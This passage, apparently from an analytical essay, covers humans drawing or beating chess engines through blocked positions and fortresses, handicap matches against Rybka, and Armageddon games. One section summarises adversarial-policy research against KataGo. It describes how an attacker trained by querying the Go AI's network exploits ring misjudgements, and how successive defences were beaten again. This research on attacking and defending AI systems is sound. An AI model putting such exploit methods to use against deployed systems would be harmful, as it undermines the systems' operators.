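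The clock mattered a great deal, since three minutes over 271 moves is about two thirds of a second per move. The game also came after many less successful ones. Copeland, who watched these contests live on the Internet Chess Club, recalls, though he admits his memory is shaky, that masters first managed to draw by closing the position. Later they found ways to win through trial and error, because the engine kept making the same strategic mistakes. There seems to be no count of the games they lost along the way.

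Rybka lost a game to another engine in much the same way, though not in blitz. In 2007 it lost a ten-game match to Zappa in Mexico, 5.5–4.5. Doggers, who describes the fourth game in *What a way to win*, watched it from beside the board. Rybka had extra material, but Zappa had a fortress. Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw. Zappa's operator declined, although his engine had no way to win the position as it stood.

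While the game was still going on, the operator explained to Doggers that Rybka's score was above zero, so it would give up a pawn rather than let the fifty-move rule end the game. It did, and Zappa eventually won. The explanation is convincing because he gave it before the sacrifice. A contempt setting would make the same mistake more likely, but this loss required only that Rybka score the fortress too high.

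In these two games the defenders only had to hold their positions, and the engine's play gave them their chances to win. Against an engine that accepted the draw, the same defence would probably have led to draws.

### Nemeth's games

The best-known specialist in anti-computer play was Eduard Nemeth, an amateur with an online rating between about 2000 and 2200. In *How to beat chess computers by Eduard Nemeth*, he defended himself against claims that he had invented his games or taken moves back. He posted several games that he had played live on the Playchess server, where other people could watch.

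Nemeth also won some games without closed positions. Against Fritz 8 in 2003, he sacrificed a bishop on move six and chased the black king across the board. The engine, which was searching about nine half-moves ahead, evaluated itself as more than eight pawns ahead after its thirteenth move and more than four pawns behind after its fourteenth. Nemeth gave checkmate ten moves later. Few examples show the search horizon so clearly, but such play is the opposite of a survival strategy, because he would have lost quickly if the attack had failed.

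His later games were mostly about survival:

| Opponent | Time control | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz, 2001 | 30' | Draw | 111 |
| Spike 1.1, 2006 | 10'+3" | Win on time | 258 |
| Hiarcs 11.2, 2007 | 3'+2" | Draw | 190 |

Nemeth blocked the position in each game and then moved the same few pieces back and forth. Spike still evaluated its position as more than two pawns better when it ran out of time, so Nemeth won on time after only avoiding defeat on the board. Hiarcs had a server rating of 3234 and Nemeth had 2013. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of less than one point in a thousand games.

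We can't calculate a win rate or a survival rate from these games, because Nemeth chose which ones to show and we don't know how many he lost. Another forum member asked him whether he published every game or only the highlights. Nemeth wrote that in 2000 and 2001 it was hardly possible to beat the fastest machines. The games do show that an ordinary strong amateur could sometimes draw with a top engine.

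### What closed the gaps

Programmers worked on these weaknesses. Nemeth reported that the developers of Fritz and Shredder had seen his games and added code to counter the sacrifices he used. According to IEEE Spectrum, ChessBase gave Fritz more knowledge about where its pieces belonged in quiet positions. Before that, Fritz had often chosen a strange move because it scored a tiny fraction of a pawn better than the alternatives. Faster computers and more selective searching also let programs calculate further ahead.

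Neural networks addressed the other half of the problem, the scoring of positions. Leela's network learned from the results of millions of games it played against itself, and Stockfish added a network to its own evaluation in 2020. Such a network can learn that some blocked positions rarely lead to a win, even with extra material. Tang thought Leela had simply outplayed him in 2018, and he remarked on its aggression. However, his fortress draws show that self-play had not removed the weakness by then.

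Amateurs still report similar results against Stockfish at limited strength. In *How I won Stockfish level 8 from the starting chess position?!?!?!*, top_igrok_best describes beating the strongest of the limited versions on Lichess by blocking the position with pawns. At move 37 the engine evaluated itself as about two pawns ahead, though he considered the position a draw. It later gave up a pawn for nothing rather than allow a draw by the fifty-move rule, much as Rybka had done.

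The win depended partly on a quirk of the website. The author writes that Stockfish resigns there on move 151 even if it is ahead, so he only had to survive until then. He later reported winning again with Black, but did not say how many attempts had failed. His advice differs from the older anti-computer approach in that he recommends exchanging pieces, because fewer pieces leave fewer chances to blunder. A player hoping to win with a plan beyond the engine's search horizon would keep pieces on the board, since exchanges let the engine search deeper. For someone who only wants a draw, avoiding blunders is probably more important.

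### A later exploit in Go

Researchers found a much more serious weakness in Go programs well after the programs had surpassed the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine. The program learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could query that copy's network to predict its replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacking program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move and played far above human level.

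The attacker encourages KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network misjudges such groups and often predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until a move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

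Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists his results. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, and six of nine against another program, Leela Zero. He also beat the KGS bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A top professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

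These were wins rather than draws. A human whose attack fails in Go cannot fall back on a draw, while a chess player who closes the position can still draw even if the engine makes no further mistake.

The attacking program beats KataGo and KataGo beats top professionals, yet a novice on the research team easily beat the attacking program. No single rating for each player can produce this cycle, so neither the rating model nor the ceiling model can represent it. A rating gap is a poor guide to how a human will do after finding a specific fault in the opponent, though Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

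KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued the work with later networks and other defences. The table gives the results of attacking programs, not humans.

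| Defended version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Newer ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
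| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Each defence worked against the attacks in its training data but failed against new ones. To a human, the rings differ only slightly and are all easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could reproduce the attacks on the later networks. *Adversarial policies in Go* identifies the expert as Pelrine, who learned one of the newer attacks and beat KataGo with it.

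David Wu, KataGo's main developer, had expected slow progress. He wrote in the discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, under the name lightvector, that one of the retrained networks had improved mainly in positions shortly before the capture, so a player who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still exploit it. The same discussion mentions a report of a successful attack by a player ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary club level.

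Changing the type of network has given mixed results. KataGo's standard network combines information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that stretches across much of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, their network reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement against a known attack, but earlier defences also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

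## Fortresses: positions an engine cannot win

Several human draws against engines came from fortresses. When a fortress is sound, the attacker's strength doesn't matter. In the ceiling model, the defender's chance of making a losing mistake on each move is close to zero, so they can easily survive even fifty moves against a perfect opponent.

Extra material wins a game only if it can reach the enemy king, a weak pawn, or a square where a pawn can promote. In a fortress, the defender guards every square through which the attacking pieces could enter, and the attacker has no pawn advance or sacrifice that would open another route. The defender also needs a safe waiting move at every turn, because chess does not allow a player to pass, and a defender without a safe move would have to break the fortress.

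The most familiar fortresses arise when each side has one bishop and the two bishops move on squares of opposite colours. Neither bishop can contest the squares the other controls, and the defender can often draw when one or two pawns behind, occasionally three. These deficits are far larger than the 0.7 of a pawn that Kaufman estimated as the drawing margin at the start of the game.

### Two fortresses in detail

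An extra bishop and pawn normally win easily, but in some positions they only draw. Suppose White has a king, a dark-squared bishop and a pawn on the a-file, at the left edge of the board, and Black has only a king. The pawn promotes on a8, which is a light square. Black puts the king on a8 and moves it back and forth to the next square, b8. If White takes b8 away, the game is drawn by stalemate, because the king has no legal move and the bishop can't check it on a8. With a light-squared bishop, White could check the king out of the corner and promote the pawn.

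The mathematician Roger Penrose composed a more extreme example, which his new Penrose Institute published in 2017 as a puzzle that people could solve and computers could not. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but Black's king, queen and rooks are trapped behind blocked pawns at the left edge of the board. Only the bishops can move, and all three move only on dark squares, while White's king and pawns stand on light ones.

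White has seven legal moves in this position. The four king moves all go to light squares and draw. The three pawn moves lose because two of them capture a rook, which breaks open the wall, and the other releases the black king. White therefore ignores the rooks and keeps the king on light squares. The king can always step diagonally from one light square to another, where no bishop can attack it, so White never runs out of waiting moves.

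### Why engines misjudge them

ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) gives two engines' evaluations of the Penrose position. Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5 put Black 24.91 pawns ahead after searching 34 half-moves.

As in Rybka's blocked games, nothing changes within the search horizon, so the engine's score stays enormous until the fifty-move limit falls within that horizon. A human can use a much shorter argument. A dark-squared bishop never reaches a light square, so there is no need to check future positions one by one.

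The number of bishops makes no difference to that argument, but it greatly affects how quickly a search finds the draw. When ChessBase removed two of the three bishops, Fritz 13 found the draw in seconds, but with only one removed it did not find it in a reasonable time. Peter Kasinski reported in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* that Komodo also found the draw immediately with two bishops gone. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, found the same pattern with a browser version of Stockfish, which recognised the draw against one bishop but not against two. A single bishop can reach few different positions, so the search soon finds that every line repeats. Each extra bishop multiplies the number of positions, so the search takes longer to find this.

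Replacing the material count with a neural network does not remove the problem. A network trained on self-play learns from positions in games between strong programs, and those games do not produce three bishops of the same colour facing a walled-in queen.

### A wrong score, a wrong move and a lost half-point

An engine can score a drawn position wrongly and still play the right moves. *Two Chances to Prove that You are Actually Smarter than Stockfish!*, a post on Lichess, has a puzzle in which White forces a draw in three moves by reaching the ending with the wrong-coloured bishop. Stockfish found all three moves but still scored the final position as 1.7 pawns worse for White. In another drawn position of the same type, it gave the side with the bishop an advantage of 4.1 pawns. An engine with access to a tablebase, a database of solved endings with few pieces, would identify both as draws.

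Devangshu Datta, a chess columnist for Business Standard, wrote in 2017 that an engine defending the Penrose position would find the right moves while evaluating its position as lost. ChessBase expected the same, although it had not tested whether an older engine might take a rook to reduce its material deficit.

An engine can also choose the wrong move. In a 1970 game against Arshak Petrosian, Laszlo Hazai was strategically lost with Black and offered his queen for a knight. Petrosian took it. Hazai recaptured with a pawn and then closed the last open part of the board, and White's queen never got in. White could have won by leaving the queen alone and going after a weak pawn. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, report that the leading engines of the time also took the queen, turning a win into a draw. A defending engine can also miss a draw. ChessBase describes a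 composed position from 1992 in which White can draw only by giving up still more material, and says that engines choose another plan and lose.

Fortresses have also affected games between top engines. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela as an almost certain win. Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress, Stockfish later sacrificed a rook to try to break in, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. If Stockfish had a better plan earlier, its wrong evaluation lost it half a point, though it still won the match. *Leela saw this endgame fortress in 16 ply ahead* (Nay Lin Tun) reports that in a January 2021 game, Leela saved itself against Stockfish with a fortress it had detected 16 half-moves in advance.

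The engine's misjudgement helps a human defender mostly before the fortress is complete, when the engine can still win another way but its score doesn't show that it needs to. Once the fortress is complete, a correct score would not help the engine win. It could only keep the engine from overreaching, as Rybka did against Nakamura.

### Detecting a fortress from flat scores

Guid and Bratko's method uses the engine's scores. In a won position, a deeper search usually finds more progress, so the score rises with depth, but in a fortress there is no progress to find and the score stays flat. After Petrosian captured the queen, for instance, Rybka's evaluation stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves.

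They tested the idea on twelve fortresses from an endgame manual by the trainer Mark Dvoretsky, using Rybka and Houdini at the same range of depths. In all twelve, both engines' scores stopped changing noticeably beyond a certain depth. Every position was a fortress, so the test did not measure how often won positions also produce flat scores.

In another of Guid and Bratko's examples, White can win a position that looks like a fortress by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. The scores of Rybka's top moves were flat up to depth 20, and in its normal mode Rybka did not recommend the winning move even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice ranked first at depth 17. They therefore suggest that an engine with flat scores should examine all its moves and look for one whose score is rising, even if that score is still low.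 Examining every move to depth 12 took less than ten seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

Flat scores can even save a defender who has no fortress. A king and rook always win against a bare king if they have time to organise, but a 2006 version of Rybka gave all such winning positions the same score when it searched four or more half-moves ahead, so the scores did not favour moves that made progress. In 100 games from positions where checkmate should have taken 16 moves, Rybka failed to win 19 times within the fifty-move limit when searching ten half-moves ahead. It won every game when searching only two half-moves ahead. Later versions did not have this fault.

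### Tests of neural engines

In 2021 the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on a collection of fortresses, including versions he made by adding or removing pieces. According to a summary by Zahavy and colleagues, even the best network failed on some positions after a million simulations, each of which follows one line of play and evaluates the resulting position. In many cases Leela had not explored the right move enough. In others it chose the right move but scored the position wrongly. Results improved when he considered several of Leela's preferred moves instead of just one. He suggested that a group of engines with different skills might do better.

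Zahavy and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this with AlphaZero, the self-taught program on which Leela is based. They trained ten players within one network and rewarded nine of them for placing their pieces differently from the other players. Player 0, the tenth, was rewarded only for results. Each player searches the position separately, and a rule then uses the search statistics to select the player whose move is played.

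Two of the test sets involve fortresses. The Penrose set has 53 positions: two by Penrose, many variations on them, and other fortresses and blocked positions. A program scores a point if its evaluation after searching is close enough to the true result, so this set tests only whether the program evaluates positions correctly. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, some of which involve building a fortress, and a program has to find every correct move.

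| Program | Penrose set, 2 minutes | Penrose set, 20 minutes | Challenge set, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% | 47% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% | 51% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% | 53% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% | 30% |
| Team, player chosen by rule | 42% | 50% | 42% |
| Team, at least one player correct | 43% | 55% | 53% |

The AlphaZero programs in the 20-minute columns also had more training, so their improvement does not come from thinking time alone. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses. That code gave it a clear lead over Stockfish 15 at two minutes but hardly any lead at twenty minutes.

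Diversity did little to improve results on the Penrose set. Player 0 alone scored 50% after 20 minutes, the same as the whole team with its selection rule. The team solved two difficult Penrose positions, but Stockfish 15 had the better overall score. People chose or composed all of these test positions to confuse engines, so the percentages do not measure how often an engine misjudges a fortress in a normal game.

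In a separate experiment, Zahavy and colleagues let a smaller AlphaZero start half of its training games from the test positions, without giving it the answers. It then evaluated 51 of the 53 Penrose positions correctly, up from about 4% before this training. (The 4% conflicts with the 41% in the table, perhaps because the paper uses two different tolerances for a correct evaluation.) When they also varied how close the starting positions were to the fifty-move limit, it got all 53 right. The network can therefore represent fortresses, and it failed earlier because it had trained on too few of them.

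AlphaZero's training did not generalise far. After training on 36 randomly chosen positions, it evaluated 15 of the other 17 correctly, but those 17 included variations on positions it had already seen. When the test set was instead the best-known Penrose position and its variations, none of which were in the training set, it got only two of 17 right. KataGo's defences were similarly limited.

### Why developers gave fortresses low priority

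Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in thousands of games between the old and new versions. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* says that fortresses are fairly rare, and that detecting them has not usually added enough strength to justify more complicated code. The commenter thinks it would be easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish that handled them properly.

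A commenter on Quality Chess' *Chasing the unachievable* points out that checking every position for a fortress would also slow an engine's calculation. The engine could check only the likely positions, but a crude test for finding them would miss many fortresses or trigger too many checks, and a careful test would itself be slow.

Several changes to Stockfish got around this by using information the engine already had. After Stockfish added a neural network in 2020, it still used its older, faster evaluation for a time when one side was well ahead in material. Speed usually mattered more than accuracy in such positions, but they included fortresses, where the old evaluation was least accurate. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* describes a change that made Stockfish rely more on the network the longer the game went without a capture or pawn move. In the longer of its two tests,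 the new version won 1,747 games, lost 1,590 and drew 26,431, a gain of about two rating points.

A later change, in Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker*, made the switch happen sooner. Stockfish gained slightly less than one rating point over 73,616 longer games, with 183 more wins than losses, and about two points in a smaller retest. Another change restored an older rule that made Stockfish search certain lines more deeply to help it keep a fortress. According to SFisGOD (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200808-0633*, the developers had removed the rule when Stockfish had only its old evaluation, but it became useful again with the network.

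Self-play probably understates how much these changes matter for human survival. Two copies of Stockfish misjudge the same fortresses as lost, so the losing copy doesn't particularly favor them. A human who knows about this weakness can aim for a fortress from the first move.

Stockfish's developers say that version 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions. They credit changes to the search, including a feature called correction history, which adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search. Their announcement gives no figures for fortresses. Stockfish 19 has since been released, and there seems to be no published test of either version on the Penrose set or a similar collection.

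The evidence on Leela is mixed. In April 2025 it found the queen sacrifice that Stockfish had not predicted. But *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence*, which uses fortresses in an argument about AI takeover, shows a simple locked position where White's extra rooks are useless. It reports that Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White and that Leela does no better.

### Reaching a fortress

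Against an engine, reaching a fortress is much harder for a human than holding it. A player can fail to reach even the simplest kind. The Lichess post describes a blindfold game in which the writer's opponent could have drawn against a pawn and a wrong-coloured bishop by heading for the correct corner. The opponent moved his king the other way, could not get back, and lost.

At most stages the attacker also has ways to avoid a fortress, such as keeping a pawn exchange available, staying out of an ending with bishops of opposite colours, or refusing a sacrifice. Hazai's fortress depended on Petrosian taking the queen. The engine Hiarcs had less choice against the grandmaster Ilya Smirin in 2002. Smirin was in trouble in an ending and offered an exchange of bishops, which Hiarcs could decline only by playing on with bishops of opposite colours. Hiarcs accepted, and Smirin used his knight and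 pawns to shut out its king and remaining bishop. They drew nine moves after he completed the barrier. Better evaluation would help an engine see such a plan coming, but the engine would not always be able to prevent it.

Humans are sometimes wrong about fortresses too. For more than a century, players believed that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by defending in a corner. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take up to 66 moves. From the best-known defensive position, which Kling and Horwitz published as a draw in 1851, the bishops win in 45 moves.

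Nobody seems to have counted how often fortresses occur in games, or how many games they have saved against engines. The closest figure is Tang's three fortress draws in eight one-minute games, but so few games at that speed are weak evidence about serious play. An analyst could probably make a count by searching a large collection of games between humans and engines for draws in which the engine's score stayed high and flat for many moves, then checking the positions by hand. In 2012 Guid and Bratko proposed a larger test of their method for detecting fortresses, but not a measurement of how often fortresses save games.

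## A grandmaster with draw odds against Rybka, 2008

In January 2008 the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight games against Rybka with draw odds, so he only had to avoid losing. The match is the most direct test of how much easier it is to survive than to win, though eight games is a very small sample.

Benjamin, a three-time US champion rated about 2600, knew engines well. Larry Kaufman, who worked on Rybka at the time, wrote that Benjamin had beaten Deep Blue 2–0 in 1995 and then become its chess consultant. Banks, in *Details about the Rybka v Joel Benjamin match*, reposted this from Kaufman's announcement of an earlier match in 2007.

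Benjamin had White in all eight games, which were played at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Rybka won six and drew two, winning the match 6–2 under draw-odds scoring, or 7–1 under normal scoring. Benjamin's win rate was 0% and his survival rate was 25%. Forum members found and posted most of the games after modolief (2022) asked for them in *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match*.

In the 2007 discussion, a forum member called Steve B proposed giving Benjamin draw odds, but only when he played Black. He thought grandmasters of Benjamin's strength could still play nearly level with an engine as White. In 2008 Benjamin had both White and draw odds, and he would have scored only one point out of eight under normal scoring.

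### How Benjamin lost a level endgame and held a fortress

In game 1 Benjamin exchanged queens on move 15, which left the two sides with identical material. A reader of Chess Daily News (2008) called this a wise anti-computer strategy, because a game without queens is more likely to end in a draw. The players then exchanged most of the other pieces, and by move 36 each had a rook and four pawns.

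The endgame looked level, but Rybka's rook was more active. It attacked two of Benjamin's pawns at once, and he could defend only one. Rybka took the other on move 38 and advanced its own pawn on the same file. Benjamin resigned three moves later. Exchanging queens had made a quick loss to a direct attack less likely, but he still had to play the endgame accurately.

Game 4 was a 139-move draw. The queens came off on move 11, and by move 19 the pawns had locked most of the board. For almost fifty moves both sides moved their pieces back and forth, making only one pawn move between them. Rybka then advanced a central pawn to attack a bishop. After a series of captures, Benjamin was down a piece but had two extra pawns.

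Benjamin's remaining knight stood directly in front of one of Rybka's pawns. After he pushed a pawn on move 89, none of Rybka's six pawns could move. Rybka had used a pawn move to restart the fifty-move count against Zappa a few months earlier, but it could not do that here. Benjamin moved one rook back and forth until the game ended, fifty moves after his last pawn move.

He also drew either game 2 or game 3, so the match stood at 2–2 halfway through. He then lost the last four games. Fatigue may have contributed, since he was playing two games a day and game 4 had been very long. But two draws placed at random among eight games would both fall in the first half about one time in five.

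Benjamin also played less cautiously in the last four games. Utzinger (2008) judged in *GM Benjamin vs Rybka (Game 6) 0-1 (Comments)* that Rybka already stood better after 16 moves of game 6, and Benjamin resigned on move 21 when he was about to lose a piece. In game 7 he advanced all three pawns in front of his own king. In game 8 Rybka forced his king into the middle of the board, and he resigned on move 32. Draw odds gave him a reason to keep the position closed, but he managed this fully only in game 4.

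Kaufman's preparation probably contributed too. In the 2022 discussion he recalled preparing a line of the Philidor Defence for Rybka. Rybka played it in games 1, 7 and 8, and Benjamin lost all three, which was half of his losses. Kaufman now thinks the line gives White a clear advantage, but in 2008 it was hard to find out why. A few months after the match, Kaufman played it against Benjamin in a tournament, and Benjamin soon agreed to a draw. Kaufman adds that the draw guaranteed Benjamin at least a share of first place, so the opening was not his only reason to accept.

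### What the score says about draw odds

The Elo formula converts a match score into a rating gap of 400 × log10(winner's points ÷ loser's points). A score of 7–1 gives 338 points and 6–2 gives 191, so the special scoring reduced the apparent gap by about 147 points.

This does not give an estimate of d, the draw parameter in Rao and Kupper's formula, because a survival rate of 25% only tells us that g − d = 191, where g is the gap in strength. We would need Benjamin's win rate to separate g from d, but he won no games, which is consistent with any large value of d. If d is 215, as in the earlier example, then g is 406, Benjamin would win about one game in 37, and draw odds would be worth 215 points to him.

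The 147 points mostly reflect the change in scoring. Benjamin won no games, so counting his draws as wins doubled his score from one point to two. Doubling a very small score reduces the rating gap by about 120 points (400 × log10 2), however often the two players tend to draw. The reduction is somewhat larger here because Benjamin's original score, one point out of eight, was not very small.

The survival rate is also very uncertain. With two draws in eight games, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. The interval for the win rate, with no wins in those games, is 0% to 37%. Measuring a survival rate of 25% to within ten percentage points would take about 70 games.

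Kaufman estimated in 2022 that Rybka had performed at a rating of about 2973. To Benjamin's 2600 he added 338 for the 7–1 score and 35 because Rybka had Black in every game. After adjusting for hardware, software and changes in human ratings, he estimated about 2825 for an older version of Rybka on a single thread of a modern processor. He said this was probably the most reliable rating of a modern engine based on games against grandmasters.

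That may be true, but the figure is rough. One more draw for Benjamin would have lowered it by 83 points. The estimate also uses normal scoring, even though Benjamin had no reason to take risks to win, so it may not reflect how Rybka would have done in an ordinary match.

### Other kinds of help

Kaufman and his colleagues arranged several other handicap matches in 2007 and 2008, and he later helped run a similar one with Komodo. The results below are from the human side. Every match except the last was against Rybka.

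| Match | Help for the human | Games | Won–drawn–lost | Win rate | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehlvest, March 2007 | One pawn | 8 | 1–3–4 | 13% | 50% |
| Ehlvest, July 2007 | White, double time | 6 | 0–3–3 | 0% | 50% |
| Benjamin, August 2007 | One pawn | 8 | 1–5–2 | 13% | 75% |
| Benjamin, January 2008 | White, draw odds | 8 | 0–2–6 | 0% | 25% |
| Dzindzichashvili, March 2008 | White, one pawn | 8 | 2–4–2 | 25% | 75% |
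| Dzindzichashvili, July 2008 | White, the f7 pawn | 4 | 0–3–1 | 0% | 75% |
| Perelshteyn, 2008 | White, ten times as much time | 2 | 0–1–1 | 0% | 50% |
| Milov, September 2008 | White | 2 | 0–1–1 | 0% | 50% |
| Milov, September 2008 | White, the f7 pawn | 2 | 1–1–0 | 50% | 100% |
| Milov, September 2008 | A rook for a knight | 4 | 1–3–0 | 25% | 100% |
| Erenburg–Komodo | White, thirty times as much time | 4 | 0–1–3 | 0% | 25% |

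In the matches at one-pawn odds, Rybka started each game missing a different pawn. Starting without the f7 pawn is a bigger handicap than starting without most others, because that pawn shelters Black's king and removing it does little to free Black's other pieces. At odds of a rook for a knight, Rybka started without a rook and Milov without a knight.

Extra material helped the grandmasters far more than anything else. In the 34 games where they had it, they won 6 (18%) and survived in 25 (74%). In the other 22 games, they won none and survived in 8 (36%). The benefit of extra material may be even greater than this, because most of the pawn-odds games were faster than 90'+30", and Kaufman thinks engines do much better against humans in faster games.

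Benjamin's two matches point the same way. He survived six of eight games with an extra pawn and two of eight with draw odds. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time, so these two matches are weak evidence on their own.

Benjamin's one win at pawn odds was a forfeit. *The Year 2007 in Review* lists the match as two wins for Rybka, one loss and five draws, but *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) explains that Rybka's team forfeited a game because it had set an invalid option. The players replayed the game, and counting the replay changes the score from 4.5–3.5 to 5–3, so the replay was a draw. Benjamin's win rate then falls to zero, and his survival rate stays at 75%.

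Even players who started ahead often drew. In the third game of the July 2008 match, Roman Dzindzichashvili increased his advantage to about two pawns, but he ran short of time and offered a draw. Kaufman accepted, then let Rybka play out the final position from both sides at three seconds a move, and White won. Dzindzichashvili had an advantage in two other games and drew those too. Kaufman had set Rybka's contempt to 0.6 of a pawn to keep him from drawing after losing most of his initial advantage, but Dzindzichashvili still drew three of the four games. An earlier attempt at this match, which the table leaves out, ended after Dzindzichashvili fell ill and lost three games.

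Contempt could also conflict with Rybka's normal play. Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, complained that Rybka often closed the position when it was behind in material, to make a draw more likely. This was reasonable for the side with less material, but closed positions suited its human opponents. In one game that Rybka started without its f7 pawn, Milov prepared an attack behind a closed position while Rybka made waiting moves, and he won.

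### How draw odds compare with time and material

Kaufman estimated the value of some of these handicaps from games between engines. For a player rated 2700, he put the f7 pawn at about 500 rating points, a rook for a knight at about 450, and the white pieces at about 50. These estimates are rough because he extrapolated them from fast games. The online calculator mentioned earlier puts draw odds at 204 points for players rated 2600, so draw odds are probably worth more than having White but less than half as much as the f7 pawn.

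Time odds are harder to value, because they depend on the hardware. Eugene Perelshteyn had 90'+30" against Rybka's 9'+3" in 2008, and he lost one game and drew the other. In the discussion Banks, *Rybka v GM Perelshteyn 1.5-0.5*, the poster Marc MP objected that Rybka's eight-core computer was about 15 times faster than his own older one. Even with a tenth of Perelshteyn's time, Rybka could therefore do more computation than it could have done on Marc MP's computer with equal time. Other posters disagreed about whether Perelshteyn's draw was a fortress or a level position that Rybka took a long time to recognise as drawn.

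Sergey Erenburg received much larger time odds against Komodo. Copeland reports in *Komodo Beats Erenburg In Time Odds Match* that Erenburg had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Komodo had 3 minutes plus 1 second per move. Komodo also ran on one processor core instead of its usual 24, which left it with 1/720 of the processor time it would have had with Erenburg's clock and all its cores. It could not calculate during Erenburg's turns, and it had only three moves of prepared openings and no tablebases. Komodo still won the match 3.5–0.5.

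Erenburg nearly drew a second time in the last game, where his position seemed almost certain to be drawn until he made a mistake on move 39 that lost a pawn and then the game. Reducing the engine's thinking time did not help him avoid this kind of mistake. Kaufman suggested that the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, might be a match for Komodo at these odds, but Copeland thought this was optimistic.

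Draw odds don't change the position or the engine's strength. They help a human player only by making a draw worth more and giving the player a clear reason to aim for one. The other matches in which the human had no extra material can therefore be rescored as if they had used draw odds. Jaan Ehlvest, who had White and double time in July 2007, would have tied his match 3–3. Milov and Perelshteyn would each have tied 1–1, and Erenburg would have lost 3–1. Including Benjamin's match, which did use draw odds, the engines would have won 14–8. They actually won 14 of these games, drew 8 and lost none.

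The rescoring assumes that both sides would have played the same way, which is unlikely. Rybka might have chosen riskier openings, and the humans might have tried harder to exchange pieces. After his match, Kaufman noted that it was hard for Rybka to win with Black against very conservative play, and that it needed special openings to do so. Milov had drawn the second of his level games with a quiet, symmetrical opening and an endgame that was easy to hold despite being a pawn down.

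Milov believed that he could play a competitive match with only the white pieces if he had a month to prepare with a copy of Rybka. Kaufman doubted that any human could score more than about 30% that way. If a player scored 30% entirely through draws, he would draw 60% of the games, enough to win a match at draw odds. So even by Kaufman's estimate, a well-prepared elite grandmaster might have beaten the Rybka of 2008 under Benjamin's rules.

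No grandmaster seems to have played a formal match at draw odds against an engine since Benjamin did in 2008. Engines have improved a great deal in that time. In Kaufman's 2022 tests, Komodo Dragon started each game without a knight and scored 37% over 1,000 blitz games against the public version of Rybka from Benjamin's time, with Rybka running on a single processor thread. A grandmaster with draw odds would probably survive less often against a current engine than Benjamin did.

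## Armageddon games: the price of a draw between equals

Benjamin's match shows roughly how a grandmaster with draw odds did against a much stronger opponent. Armageddon games between grandmasters are better evidence of how much draw odds are worth, because the players are close in strength and organisers give White extra time to make the game fair. If White and Black then win about equally often, the extra time is worth about as much as the draw odds.

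Organisers usually keep an Armageddon game for the end of a tiebreak. In July 2026 Alireza Firouzja and Nodirbek Abdusattorov drew two tiebreak games in Zagreb, and Firouzja then drew the deciding game with Black to win the tiebreak (ChessBase, *Alireza Firouzja beats Nodirbek Abdusattorov in Armageddon*, 2026). A month later Wesley So won the Sinquefield Cup by drawing with Black against Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, who missed several winning chances (ChessBase, *So beats Pragg in Armageddon, claims Sinquefield Cup title*, 2026).

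With equal time, Black would be a clear favourite. Suppose equal players draw 55% of their games, as in the earlier example, and the first move is worth 35 rating points to White. Rao and Kupper's formula then gives Black a 74% chance of avoiding defeat. The real figure is probably lower, because Armageddon games are fast and fast games end in fewer draws.

### Bidding for Black

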